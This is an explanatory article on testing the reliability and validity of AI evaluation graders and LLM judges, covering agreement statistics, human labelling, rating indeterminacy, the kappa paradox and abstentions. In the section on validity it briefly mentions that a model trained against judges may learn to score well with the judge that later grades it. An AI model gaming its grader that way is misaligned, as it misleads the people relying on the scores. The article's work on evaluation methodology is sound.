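# Measuring how reliable an evaluation's graders are, and showing users when to trust a verdict

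## What graders are and how they go wrong

An evaluation of an AI system consists of tasks that the system attempts and a grader that marks each attempt. The grader may be a person, a computer program, an answer key or a language model (a system such as GPT-4 or Claude that produces text in reply to text). A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the share of answers that the grader passed. Readers tend to overlook that this score depends on the grader as well as the system. It rises whenever the grader passes a wrong answer and falls whenever the grader fails a correct one. Meta-evaluation is the testing of the grader itself.

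Faulty grading can have a large effect on scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After the company fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model takes its actions), the score rose to 95%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the grading fixes, since the scaffold changed too.

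Grader errors can also cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader fails 6 of the correct answers and passes 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The score is 54 + 8 = 62%, close to the truth, although 14 verdicts (the marks a grader gives to single answers or pairs of answers) are wrong. This matters little to someone who only wants the average, but someone who uses the verdicts to decide which answers to keep will be wrong about one time in seven.

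### The graders in use

A human grader marks the answer, often with a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer must contain. Other graders are usually judged against expert marking, but it is slow and expensive. A program is fast and cheap, and it normally gives the same answer the same mark each time. It can compare an answer with a key, run tests on submitted code, or check a database to see whether an agent booked the flight it claims to have booked. But it can fail a valid answer written in a form the programmer did not foresee, as it did with 96.12, and its tests or key may contain mistakes. Anthropic recommends using programs where the task permits them, language models where the task needs more flexibility, and people sparingly, as a check.

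Open-ended answers can't be graded with an answer key, and there are far more of them than experts can read. According to *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), evaluators turned to language models because the volume of evaluations grew and hand grading took too much time and money. A language model used this way is called a judge or autograder. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research organisation RAND, counts the rubric and the prompt template as parts of the judge too, so one model with two rubrics makes two judges. It adds that evaluators rarely test this whole configuration systematically or report its reliability beside the benchmark results.

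In single-answer grading, a model judge sees one answer and returns a score or a pass. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added. Comparing every pair among 10 systems takes 45 comparisons per question, and among 100 systems it takes 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this, but they note that it can miss small differences between two good answers and that its scores are likely to shift more when the judge's underlying model changes. A judge can also grade one rubric criterion at a time, and Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion rather than one judge for all of them.

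Any of these forms can include a reference solution, which can help a good deal on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was shown a solution it had written independently. A model can also misjudge answers to a problem it is able to solve. In one of their examples, GPT-4 solved an elementary problem correctly on its own but misjudged it when shown a wrong answer.

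### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which social scientists developed to turn abstract ideas such as democracy into numbers, distinguishes reliability from validity. A measuring instrument is reliable to the extent that it gives the same reading when someone measures the same thing again. Its scores are valid to the extent that they reflect the quality the evaluator set out to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to judges. In the framework, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. The simplest check of a grader's reliability is its repeatability, or how often it gives the same verdict on the same answer.

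Repeatability alone is weak evidence of validity. A judge that passes every answer would return the same verdicts on the 100 answers above in each of a thousand runs, so its repeatability would be perfect. It would also judge 60 of them correctly, and on an easier test where the system gets 90 right, it would judge 90 correctly. But its verdicts would be uninformative, because wrong answers are as certain to pass as correct ones. Poor reliability does limit validity, because a judge whose verdict on an answer changes at random from run to run cannot be right every time.

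*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder case among 21 real judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a pair. An impartial judge that sees every pair in both orders should pick each position equally often, but Qwen was 19 percentage points off an even split. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, it picked the right answer 64.5% of the time, while chance would give about 50%.

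Norman and colleagues treat position bias in judges as a failure of validity, while Chehbouni and colleagues discuss it under reliability. The classification depends on what counts as repeating the same measurement. Qwen is almost perfectly consistent when it judges the same pair of answers in the same order, but it is often inconsistent when the order is swapped. Anyone who calls a judge "reliable" therefore needs to say what the testers held fixed and what they varied.

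### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Together, they identify the judge that passes everything, which has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The grader that reported 62% passed 54 of the 60 correct answers, for a sensitivity of 90%, and failed 32 of the 40 incorrect answers, for a specificity of 80%.

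The base rate is the share of answers in the test set that are truly correct, 60% in that example. It is a property of the answers, but it affects how much harm the grader's errors do. If the same grader, with both rates unchanged, marks a weaker system that gets only 20 of 100 questions right, it passes 18 correct answers and 16 wrong ones and reports a score of 34%. The score is now 14 points too high instead of 2, and nearly half of the passes are mistakes. Nobody could have predicted this from a single accuracy figure measured on one set of answers.

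Measuring all three quantities requires knowing which answers are correct. In practice, testers rely on reference labels, usually from human experts, so any errors in those labels carry over into the measurements.

### Two meanings of calibration

People who work on judges use the word "calibration" in two largely unrelated senses. When Anthropic writes that judges should be "closely calibrated with human experts", it means that developers should repeatedly compare the judge's marks with the experts' and refine the judge until the two differ little. In forecasting, calibration means that confidence matches how often a judge is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Norman and colleagues use the forecasting sense when they explain why they didn't test calibration. The measures they had in mind need token-level probabilities, which are the probabilities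 a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and most of the providers in their study do not expose them.

A judge can often agree with experts and still report poorly calibrated confidence, or the reverse. A judge that matches the experts on 90% of answers but reports 99% confidence in every verdict does well when checked against human labels, but it is overconfident. Another that matches them on 55% and always reports 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts are nearly useless. A check against experts gives only an average over many answers, so a user deciding whether to accept a single verdict needs calibrated confidence to tell safe verdicts from doubtful ones.

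### How judges became common

Statistics for measuring agreement between raters are much older than language models. Psychologists wanted to know whether two clinicians would give a patient the same diagnosis. In content analysis, where trained coders sort texts into categories, researchers wanted to know whether different coders would get the same results. This work produced measures such as Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

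Model judges spread quickly after the MT-Bench study of 2023. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same material and agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The abstract reported "over 80% agreement", on a par with agreement between humans.

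Those percentages leave out the hard cases, since they cover only comparisons in which neither side declared a tie and GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places. For first-turn answers, that was 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With the rest included, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to 66%, compared with 63% among people and 33% for random voting. GPT-4 still did about as well as people, but both look much less dependable. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being compared, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better.

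Norman and colleagues repeated the measurement without ties on their 21 judges, some of them released as late as March 2026, and got between 79% and 85%. The result has hardly changed in three years, even though models have become much stronger. This is probably because MT-Bench records preferences, on which people themselves disagree, so even a better judge could not score much above 85%.

### The case that adoption has outrun testing

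Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language models as judges before anyone had properly examined their validity. They find four assumptions behind the practice: that these judges can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that using them scales up, and that it saves money. Their strongest point is about the first assumption. Early studies validated judges by correlating their scores with human scores, which supports the judge only if the human scores were valid, and that is often doubtful. SummEval, a widely used benchmark of news summaries, had people rate qualities such as fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, comparing several summaries at once. Three later studies used it to test judges. One left fluency undefined, another wrote its own definition, and the scales across the three ranged from 1–3 to 1–100, so a correlation between the judges' scores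 and the human scores does not show what either set of scores measured.

The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that models used as judges replace the stated criterion with their own reading of it and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. It adds that developers now use judges to train models as well as to grade them, so a model may learn to score well with the kind of judge that later grades it. On cost, it cites the example of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers once praised as cheap and scalable but where data quality later declined. The paper's literature review is qualitative and, as the paper acknowledges, incomplete, so it shows that these problems occur but doesn't measure how often.

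Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the random error in the average score, but not the systematic error. In its developer documentation, Anthropic advises that many questions with slightly noisier automated grading are better than a few graded by hand. This is sound for random error. But a grader that passes 20% of wrong answers adds 8 points to the score of a system that is wrong 40% of the time, however many questions the benchmark has. The biases that UK AISI lists, such as higher marks for longer answers or for models of the judge's own family, appear to be systematic.

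On some tasks the correct answer does not depend on taste, so doubts about human opinion hardly apply. The best judges do very well on these tasks. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% agreement with the labels for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. That result does not transfer to other judges or other tasks, though. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reached 84% on MT-Bench and 66% on JudgeBench.

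A defender of model judges can also argue that human graders make mistakes too. When labellers in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught their mistakes, or its fluent explanations may have swayed them, and it is hard to tell which when the question is one of preference.

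The two camps are closer than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Chehbouni and colleagues grant that judges are valuable "when properly implemented", and UK AISI, which uses them, holds that evaluators must first test a judge on the specific task at hand. What remains in dispute is how much testing is enough. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, ask for a great deal: 45 questions for anyone who builds or reports a judge, on the grounds that correlation with a reference covers only one aspect of validity. Someone who merely receives a score can manage with fewer:

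1. Who supplied the labels that the evaluators tested the grader against, and how?
2. How often did the grader agree with those labels, beyond what chance would produce?
3. Is that close enough to the agreement among qualified people for a judge to replace one of them?
4. Do the verdicts hold when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of two answers?
5. If a program or an answer key did the marking, is it correct?
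6. Do the overall figures hold for the kind of task that the user cares about?
7. What does the score become after a correction for the grader's errors?
8. How likely is one particular verdict to be right?
9. What should a user see next to a verdict in order to know when to rely on it?

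## Collecting human labels to test a grader against

To test a grader, an evaluator needs a labelled sample, which is a set of answers that both the grader and people have marked. In the earlier example, the grader's sensitivity and specificity were given. In practice an evaluator has to estimate them from the sample, and a badly drawn sample gives wrong estimates even if every label is right.

### Choosing the answers

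The answers people label should come from the same systems and tasks as the answers to be graded, with a similar range of difficulty. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people far more often when one model was much better than the other, so an evaluator who samples mostly such pairs will overestimate how often the grader agrees with people on close ones.

A random draw from the answers to be graded solves this problem, but it may contain too few mistakes. If a system gets 90 of 100 sampled answers right, only 10 wrong answers are left for estimating specificity, and the grader's verdict on each one changes the estimate by 10 percentage points.

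Labelling equal numbers of passes and fails distorts the estimates. The grader in the example passed 62 answers, 54 of them correct, and failed 38, 6 of them correct. Suppose people label all 38 fails and a random 38 of the passes. Among those passes they will find about 33 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. Sensitivity then appears to be about 85% and specificity about 87%, when the true figures are 90% and 80%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each label by the number of answers it represents, so that each labelled pass counts 62/38, or about 1.6, times. To do this, the evaluator needs a record of how the sample was drawn.

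A judge refined against 50 labelled answers will tend to do better on those 50 than on new ones, so developers should refine the judge on one part of the sample and test it only on the rest. The right sample size depends on the use, and correcting a benchmark score for grader error has its own requirements.

### Annotators and instructions

Annotators must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and people with that expertise can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labels from expert oncologists. Such costs lead evaluators to collect fewer labels per answer, and *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that several recent datasets have only one. With only one label, evaluators can't tell whether annotators would agree on an answer.

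Even a complete human evaluation may not be repeatable. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines an evaluation that researchers had repeated twice, with contradictory results about whether it reproduced. Several model judges agreed strongly with one another and with one of the repeats, and disagreed strongly with the other. Huidrom and Belz suggest using such a pattern to decide which repeat to believe. That may be reasonable for checking a human study, but it is circular when the labels are meant to test a judge, since the models may agree because they share a bias.

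The instructions should give people the same criteria the judge is given, define the terms and explain how to label borderline cases. A pilot on a few dozen answers will usually expose gaps in the instructions. People also change their criteria as they grade, so early answers may need relabelling if the instructions are revised.

Several people should then label each answer without seeing one another's labels or the judge's verdict. A judge's explanation can change people's minds, as it did for some labellers in the MT-Bench study. The evaluator should store every individual label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it, because the individual labels can't be recovered if only the majority label is kept.

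### When five labels split three to two

Suppose five people judge whether an online comment is toxic. Two say yes and three say no.

A majority vote labels the comment not toxic, just as it would if all five annotators had agreed. A judge that calls it toxic is marked wrong, although two of the five annotators agreed with it. The label also depends on which five people were asked. If 40% of all suitable annotators would call the comment toxic, about one in three five-person panels would return a toxic majority.

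In adjudication, a more experienced person reads the comment and the annotators' reasons, then settles the label. This works well when annotators disagree because some of them made a mistake. For example, if three of the five didn't recognise a coded slur, the adjudicator should overrule them. If they disagree because the definition of "toxic" is vague, the ruling adds only a sixth opinion, and it would be better to fix the definition.

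Keeping the distribution means recording the comment as 40% toxic. A judge that labels it "not toxic" then matches 60% of the annotators and one that labels it "toxic" matches 40%, so their scores on this item differ only slightly. But the distribution preserves careless errors along with real differences of opinion, and a moderation team still has to delete the comment or leave it up. Adjudication seems better when the question has a right answer that people can miss, and keeping the distribution seems better when the answer depends on taste or interpretation.

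### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single rater often has more than one reasonable answer, whereas all of these methods assume only one. For example, a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable because context is missing or the instructions don't fully define the term. The paper calls this rating indeterminacy. Forced choice makes the rater pick one option anyway. The paper proposes asking instead for a response set, which contains every option the rater considers defensible.

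Suppose that one of the three people who answered "not toxic" would have marked both options, while the other four would have marked only the one they chose. The comment can then receive four different labels, each of which calls for its own way of measuring agreement with a judge:

| What each rater gives | How the ratings combine | Label for this comment | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
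| One option | Most common choice | Not toxic | Share of items on which the judge picks the same option, or Cohen's kappa |
| One option | Share choosing each option | 40% toxic, 60% not toxic | Distance between the human and judge distributions |
| All defensible options | Options endorsed by at least half the raters | Both | Coverage: whether the judge's answer falls in the set |
| All defensible options | Share endorsing each option | Toxic 60%, not toxic 60% | Mean squared difference between the human and judge shares |

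The shares in the last row add up to more than 100% because one rater endorsed both options. A moderation team that removes any comment that at least half the raters endorse as toxic would remove this one. If every rater had endorsed only one option, the forced votes would still have been three to two, but only 40% would have endorsed "toxic" and the comment would have stayed up.

We therefore can't tell from forced votes which situation holds. If a is the share of raters who find only "toxic" defensible, b is the share who find both answers defensible, and f is the chance that a rater in the second group picks "toxic" when forced, then the share of "toxic" votes is a + f·b. In the example, a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and f is 0, which gives 0.4, but the result would be the same if b were 0. Adding raters would make the 0.4 more precise without separating a from b. Guerdan and colleagues prove more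 generally that, in their model, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has an option for every combination of answers a rater might find defensible. Here it would be enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever they find both answers defensible.

The loss of information can mislead anyone choosing between judges, because people and models may resolve the same doubt differently. A judge may agree with the human raters about which comments are debatable, but pick "toxic" for those comments where the raters pick "not toxic". It will then score badly on forced choices. A judge that is worse at recognizing debatable comments can score better because it picks "not toxic" when in doubt, as the raters do.

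### How large the loss is

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by using different agreement measures to choose judges, then checking how well those judges performed in use. One performance measure was decision consistency, the share of items on which the judge's ratings lead to the same decision (such as keeping or removing a comment) as the human ratings.

The often-quoted loss of 34% comes from an early draft of the paper, which compared five judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on the usual measure, agreement with the most common human choice, but its decision consistency was 0.55, which is 34.5% below Mistral Small's 0.84. A preprint from August 2025, covering 11 rating tasks and eight models, reports a loss of up to 30%. The version that Guerdan and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference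 NeurIPS covers 11 tasks and nine models and reports a worst-case loss of 31%, which is the figure to cite.

The draft also shows how much the result depends on an assumption. The people who rated Civil Comments had made forced choices, so their response sets had to be modelled. The recoverable data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", and the draft assumes that a fraction β of the raters in that group would also have accepted "toxic". The 34.5% loss occurs at β = 0.3. From β = 0 to 0.2, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the most consistent judge, so the usual method chose correctly. At β = 0, the response-set measure in the last row of the table chose Mistral Small, whose consistency was 0.06, compared with 0.61 for Claude.

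The draft defends 0.3 as a plausible value by noting that the models' own answers implied 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.44 for Mistral Small. But the other three models came out between 0.04 and 0.11, and models' answers are weak evidence about people's. The argument that forced choice hides information is sound because it follows from the arithmetic. How much this matters in practice is less certain until someone collects response sets from human raters on the same items.

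In the draft's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an underspecified one, so adding a well-explained "maybe" option could save two-thirds of the ratings, at least among simulated raters.

### How disagreement flatters a judge

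Contested items can also make a judge look as good as a person when it is not. Elangovan and colleagues examined MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled every item 20 times, and they compared its most common answer for each item with the human majority. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

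| Items in MNLI (matched split) | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge majority and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the full set, the judge appears to match the people slightly better than they match one another, but the breakdown shows that this advantage comes entirely from items on which the people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues show this effect with a simulated labeller that answers at random. When two people give different labels, they have no agreement on that item, while a random label may match one of them. With enough of these items, even the random labeller can seem to do as well as a person.

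The comparison also favors the judge, because the human column compares individuals with one another, while the judge column compares two majorities, in which much of the individual noise has cancelled out. The unanimous row favors the humans instead. They agree perfectly there because the researchers selected items on which everyone agreed, and a sixth person would probably have dissented on a few. The gap between 0.83 and 1.00 therefore overstates how far the judge falls short of the humans.

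Unanimous items are still the best place to look for a judge's mistakes. On SNLI, a similar dataset, Claude contradicted a unanimous panel on about one item in five. The researchers reused existing prompts without tuning them for each model, and the models date from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence about current judges. The recommendation to report agreement separately for clear and contested items applies to any judge, and is directly relevant to whether human-level agreement is enough to replace people.

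For ratings on a scale, where people may legitimately differ, they propose comparing whole distributions. The method sorts items into groups by their median human rating, pools all the human ratings and all the judge's ratings within each group, and measures how far apart the two distributions are. The measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The overall figure averages over the groups, weighted by size:

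JSᵦ = Σᵣ (nᵣ / n) × JS(human ratings in group r, judge ratings in group r)

Here nᵣ is the number of items with median rating r, and n is the total. Plotting the same groups showed that Mistral Large 2, when rating the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, almost never gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a human median of 5. Pooling can hide rare but serious errors, such as a 4 for a summary that every person rated 1, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting the pooled measure with the results on unanimous items. Guerdan and colleagues object that the measure still relies on forced choices, so it can't distinguish raters who disagree from raters who each see several defensible answers.

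### Getting by with fewer labels

A random sample of 30 or 40 answers can be unrepresentative by chance. Unell and colleagues try to reduce that risk with Metric Match, which uses other models to choose the answers that people will label. The judge and several other models first score every answer, and the program computes how well the judge agrees with those models on the full set. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows and keeps the one on which that agreement is closest to the full-set figure. People label only that subset, and the evaluator uses the judge's agreement with them as the estimate for the full set.

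The tests used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15 datasets ranging from news summaries to medical text. Compared with random selection, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. In one medical dataset, this saved up to $1,041.67 in expert time. Metric Match had the lower average error in about 84% of comparisons, but its win rate was 65% when the task was to decide whether a judge's agreement exceeded a set threshold.

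The method assumes that a subset which represents the judge's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with people. This may fail where the models share a blind spot, because their scores won't single out the answers that would expose it. Unell and colleagues also accept a biased estimate in exchange for a smaller typical error, so the usual confidence interval formulas for random samples don't apply. They tested the method on correlation and agreement coefficients for numerical scores, so their results don't show whether it would improve estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

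Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, replace human labels with synthetic examples. A language model damages the meaning of real texts in a controlled way, so the relative quality of the resulting examples is known in advance. Researchers can then test whether an automatic metric's scores fall as the damage grows. The paper compares rankings of metrics on this synthetic data with rankings based on human judgements, in translation, question answering and summarisation. The two rankings correlated above 0.9 in multilingual question answering. The method is most useful for languages without human labels.

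A similar ranking doesn't show how often any of the metrics is wrong, though. A judge may catch every error that another model planted and still miss the subtler mistakes that real systems make. Evaluators can use synthetic data to rule out judges that miss obvious errors before paying for experts, but they need human labels on real answers to measure the error rates of the remaining judges.

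## Measuring agreement and reading the number

Suppose experts have labelled 200 answers, and 100 of them are correct. A judge marks the same answers and passes 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the incorrect ones. The usual agreement statistics for pass/fail verdicts all come from the four counts in the middle of this table:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
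| Truly incorrect | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Raw agreement, written pₒ, is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts match:

pₒ = (90 + 70) / 200 = 0.80

Some of those matches would occur even if the judge ignored the answers. The experts call half of them correct, and the judge passes 60%. If the judge handed out the same number of passes at random, it would match the experts on the following share of answers:

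pₑ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the judge gets from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse than chance.

The phi coefficient (φ) is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, here the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts:

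φ = (90 × 70 − 10 × 30) / √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80) = 6,000 / 9,798 = 0.61

Youden's J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which here is 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60. It also equals the share of correct answers the judge passes (90%) minus the share of incorrect answers it passes (30%). Methods that correct a benchmark score for grader error rely on J.

### The same judge on an easier test

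κ, φ and J nearly coincide here, but only because half of the answers are correct. Now let the judge keep its error rates and mark sets with other base rates:

| Truly correct (of 200) | Judge passes | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ | φ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
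| 180 | 168 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

When 180 of the 200 answers are correct, the judge passes 162 of the correct answers and 6 of the 20 incorrect ones. Raw agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.88, while κ falls from 0.60 to 0.47. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The judge that passes everything would have a raw agreement of 0.90 and a κ of 0 on these answers.

The reason for the fall becomes clear when κ is written in terms of J. If π is the base rate and q is the share of answers the judge passes, then

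κ = J × 2π(1 − π) / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

The fraction equals 1, and κ equals J, when half of the answers are correct or when the judge passes as many answers as are correct. The row for 100 correct answers meets the first condition, and the row for 150 meets the second. With 180 correct answers, the judge passes only 168, and the fraction drops to 0.79.

The lower κ on the easier set is not a defect, because the judge's verdicts are worth less there even though the judge has not changed. With 100 correct answers, the judge fails 80 answers, 10 of them wrongly. With 180 correct answers, it fails 32, 18 of them wrongly, so most of its fails are mistakes. J describes how well the judge separates correct from incorrect answers, so someone who wants to use the judge on a different set should look at J or at sensitivity and specificity. κ describes how well the verdicts match the labels on one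 set. Raw agreement gives the share of verdicts that are right on that set, but it doesn't show whether the judge contributed anything.

κ values from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable, and fixed thresholds for a "good" κ are hard to defend. A popular scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, without evidence, calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". The judge in the table is moderate or fair depending on what it is given to mark.

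All these figures are also subject to sampling error. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.71 for the κ of 0.60 and about 0.30 to 0.65 for the κ of 0.47. The second interval is much wider, although the sample size is the same, because only 20 incorrect answers remain.

### Five names for one number

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that for pass/fail verdicts, Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b, φ and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) are the same number. Papers that validate a judge often report several correlation coefficients, but agreement among these five confirms nothing when the verdicts are pass/fail.

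When both lists contain only zeros and ones, Pearson's formula reduces to φ, which is also called MCC. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks. In the 200-answer example, the judge's 80 fails all share the average rank 40.5, and its 120 passes all share 140.5. Replacing zeros and ones with ranks like these only shifts and stretches the scale, which doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so Spearman's coefficient also equals φ.

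Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of answers. A pair counts as agreement if the judge and the experts both pass the same answer and fail the other. They agree on 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs and rank the answers in opposite order on 10 × 30 = 300. The formula divides the difference, 6,000, by the square root of 10,000 × 9,600. The experts pass one answer and fail the other in 10,000 pairs, and the judge does so in 9,600. The result is again 6,000 / 9,798, or 0.61.

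Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and evaluators. Papers with binary verdicts tended to report accuracy, F1 or κ, while papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients do differ. The redundancy is real, but their survey suggests that it is less common than the warning implies. A more widespread problem was that papers handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs in different ways and almost never explained their choice.

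κ is not one of the five, though it is close to them. Both κ and φ have the same 6,000 on top. φ divides it by the geometric mean of 100 × 80 and 120 × 100, which is 9,798, and κ divides it by their ordinary average, which is 10,000. The two means are equal only if the judge passes as many answers as the experts do. Otherwise κ is closer to zero than φ, so a gap between them indicates that the judge's pass rate has drifted from the experts' rate.

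This gap is a rather weak diagnostic. The judge passes 120 answers when only 100 are correct, yet the gap is only 0.01. Comparing 120 with 100 directly is simpler and also shows the direction of the error.

The direction of a judge's errors matters to anyone who wants to fix it. Suppose a stricter judge passes 70 of the 100 correct answers and 10 of the 100 incorrect ones. Its raw agreement is 0.80, its κ 0.60, its φ 0.61 and its J 0.60, the same as the lenient judge's. But it rejects 30 correct answers and accepts 10 incorrect ones, while the lenient judge rejects 10 correct answers and accepts 30 incorrect ones. A team that filters medical advice would probably prefer the strict judge, and a team looking for promising drafts the lenient one. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the four counts, or at least precision and recall. Precision is the share of passes that are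 correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A reader can compute every other statistic from the four counts.

### When the judge abstains

Many judges may reply that an answer doesn't contain enough information to assess a criterion. An evaluator can leave such verdicts out, count them as fails, or keep them as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 answers. The human and the judge both mark the criterion as met on 30, as not met on 20, and as impossible to assess on 10. They differ on the other 40, and on 20 of those exactly one of them abstains. Each treatment gives a different result:

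| Treatment of abstentions | Answers counted | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Leaving out abstentions limits the agreement figure to answers where both the human and the judge gave a verdict. The figure represents the whole set only if they abstain at random. They more likely abstain on answers that are hard to grade, and then the figure overstates the judge's reliability. A judge could also raise its κ by abstaining more often.

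Counting an abstention as "not met" gives every answer a score, but it hides the difference between a judge that abstains and one that marks the same answers "not met". It can also lower or raise the score of the system being graded. An answer loses a point if the judge abstains on "cites a source", but avoids a penalty if the judge abstains on "contains a dangerous error".

With a third category, the judge also has to recognise which answers can't be assessed. Unweighted κ treats "met" versus "cannot assess" and "met" versus "not met" as equally serious disagreements. An evaluator who thinks one is more serious has to assign a weight to each kind of disagreement and publish the weights, because κ changes with them. The five correlation coefficients are also no longer equal, since that depended on having only two values.

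Rao and Callison-Burch want the abstention rate reported whichever treatment the evaluator chooses. A κ of 0.7 from a judge that abstains on 40% of answers isn't comparable to a κ of 0.7 from one that abstains on 5%. For the first treatment, they recommend reporting coverage (the share of answers on which the judge gives a verdict) and accuracy on those answers.

### Pooling several criteria

Applying a ten-criterion rubric to 200 answers produces 2,000 verdicts, which an evaluator can turn into one κ in several ways. Pooling puts all the verdicts into a single table of four counts. Averaging computes κ for each criterion and takes the mean. An evaluator can also combine each answer's verdicts into one overall pass or fail, then measure agreement on that.

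Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion that comes up in 80% of items and has a κ of 0.9, and a hard one that comes up in 5% and has a κ of 0.2. Pooling the verdicts gives a κ of about 0.85, because nearly all of them concern the easy criterion, while averaging the two κs gives 0.55. Agreement on whether an item passes overall depends on the rubric's weights and may not be close to either figure.

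Pooling can mislead even when every criterion contributes the same number of verdicts. Suppose 90 of 100 answers meet one criterion, and the judge passes all 100. Only 10 of them meet a second criterion, and the judge fails all 100. κ is 0 for each criterion because the judge gives every answer the same verdict. But the pooled table has 180 matches among 200 verdicts. Passes make up half of the labels and half of the verdicts, so chance agreement is 0.50 and the pooled κ is 0.80. The pooled κ is high only because the judge passes answers on the criterion most of them meet and fails them on the one most of them don't. Evaluators should look at each criterion separately before they quote a pooled figure.

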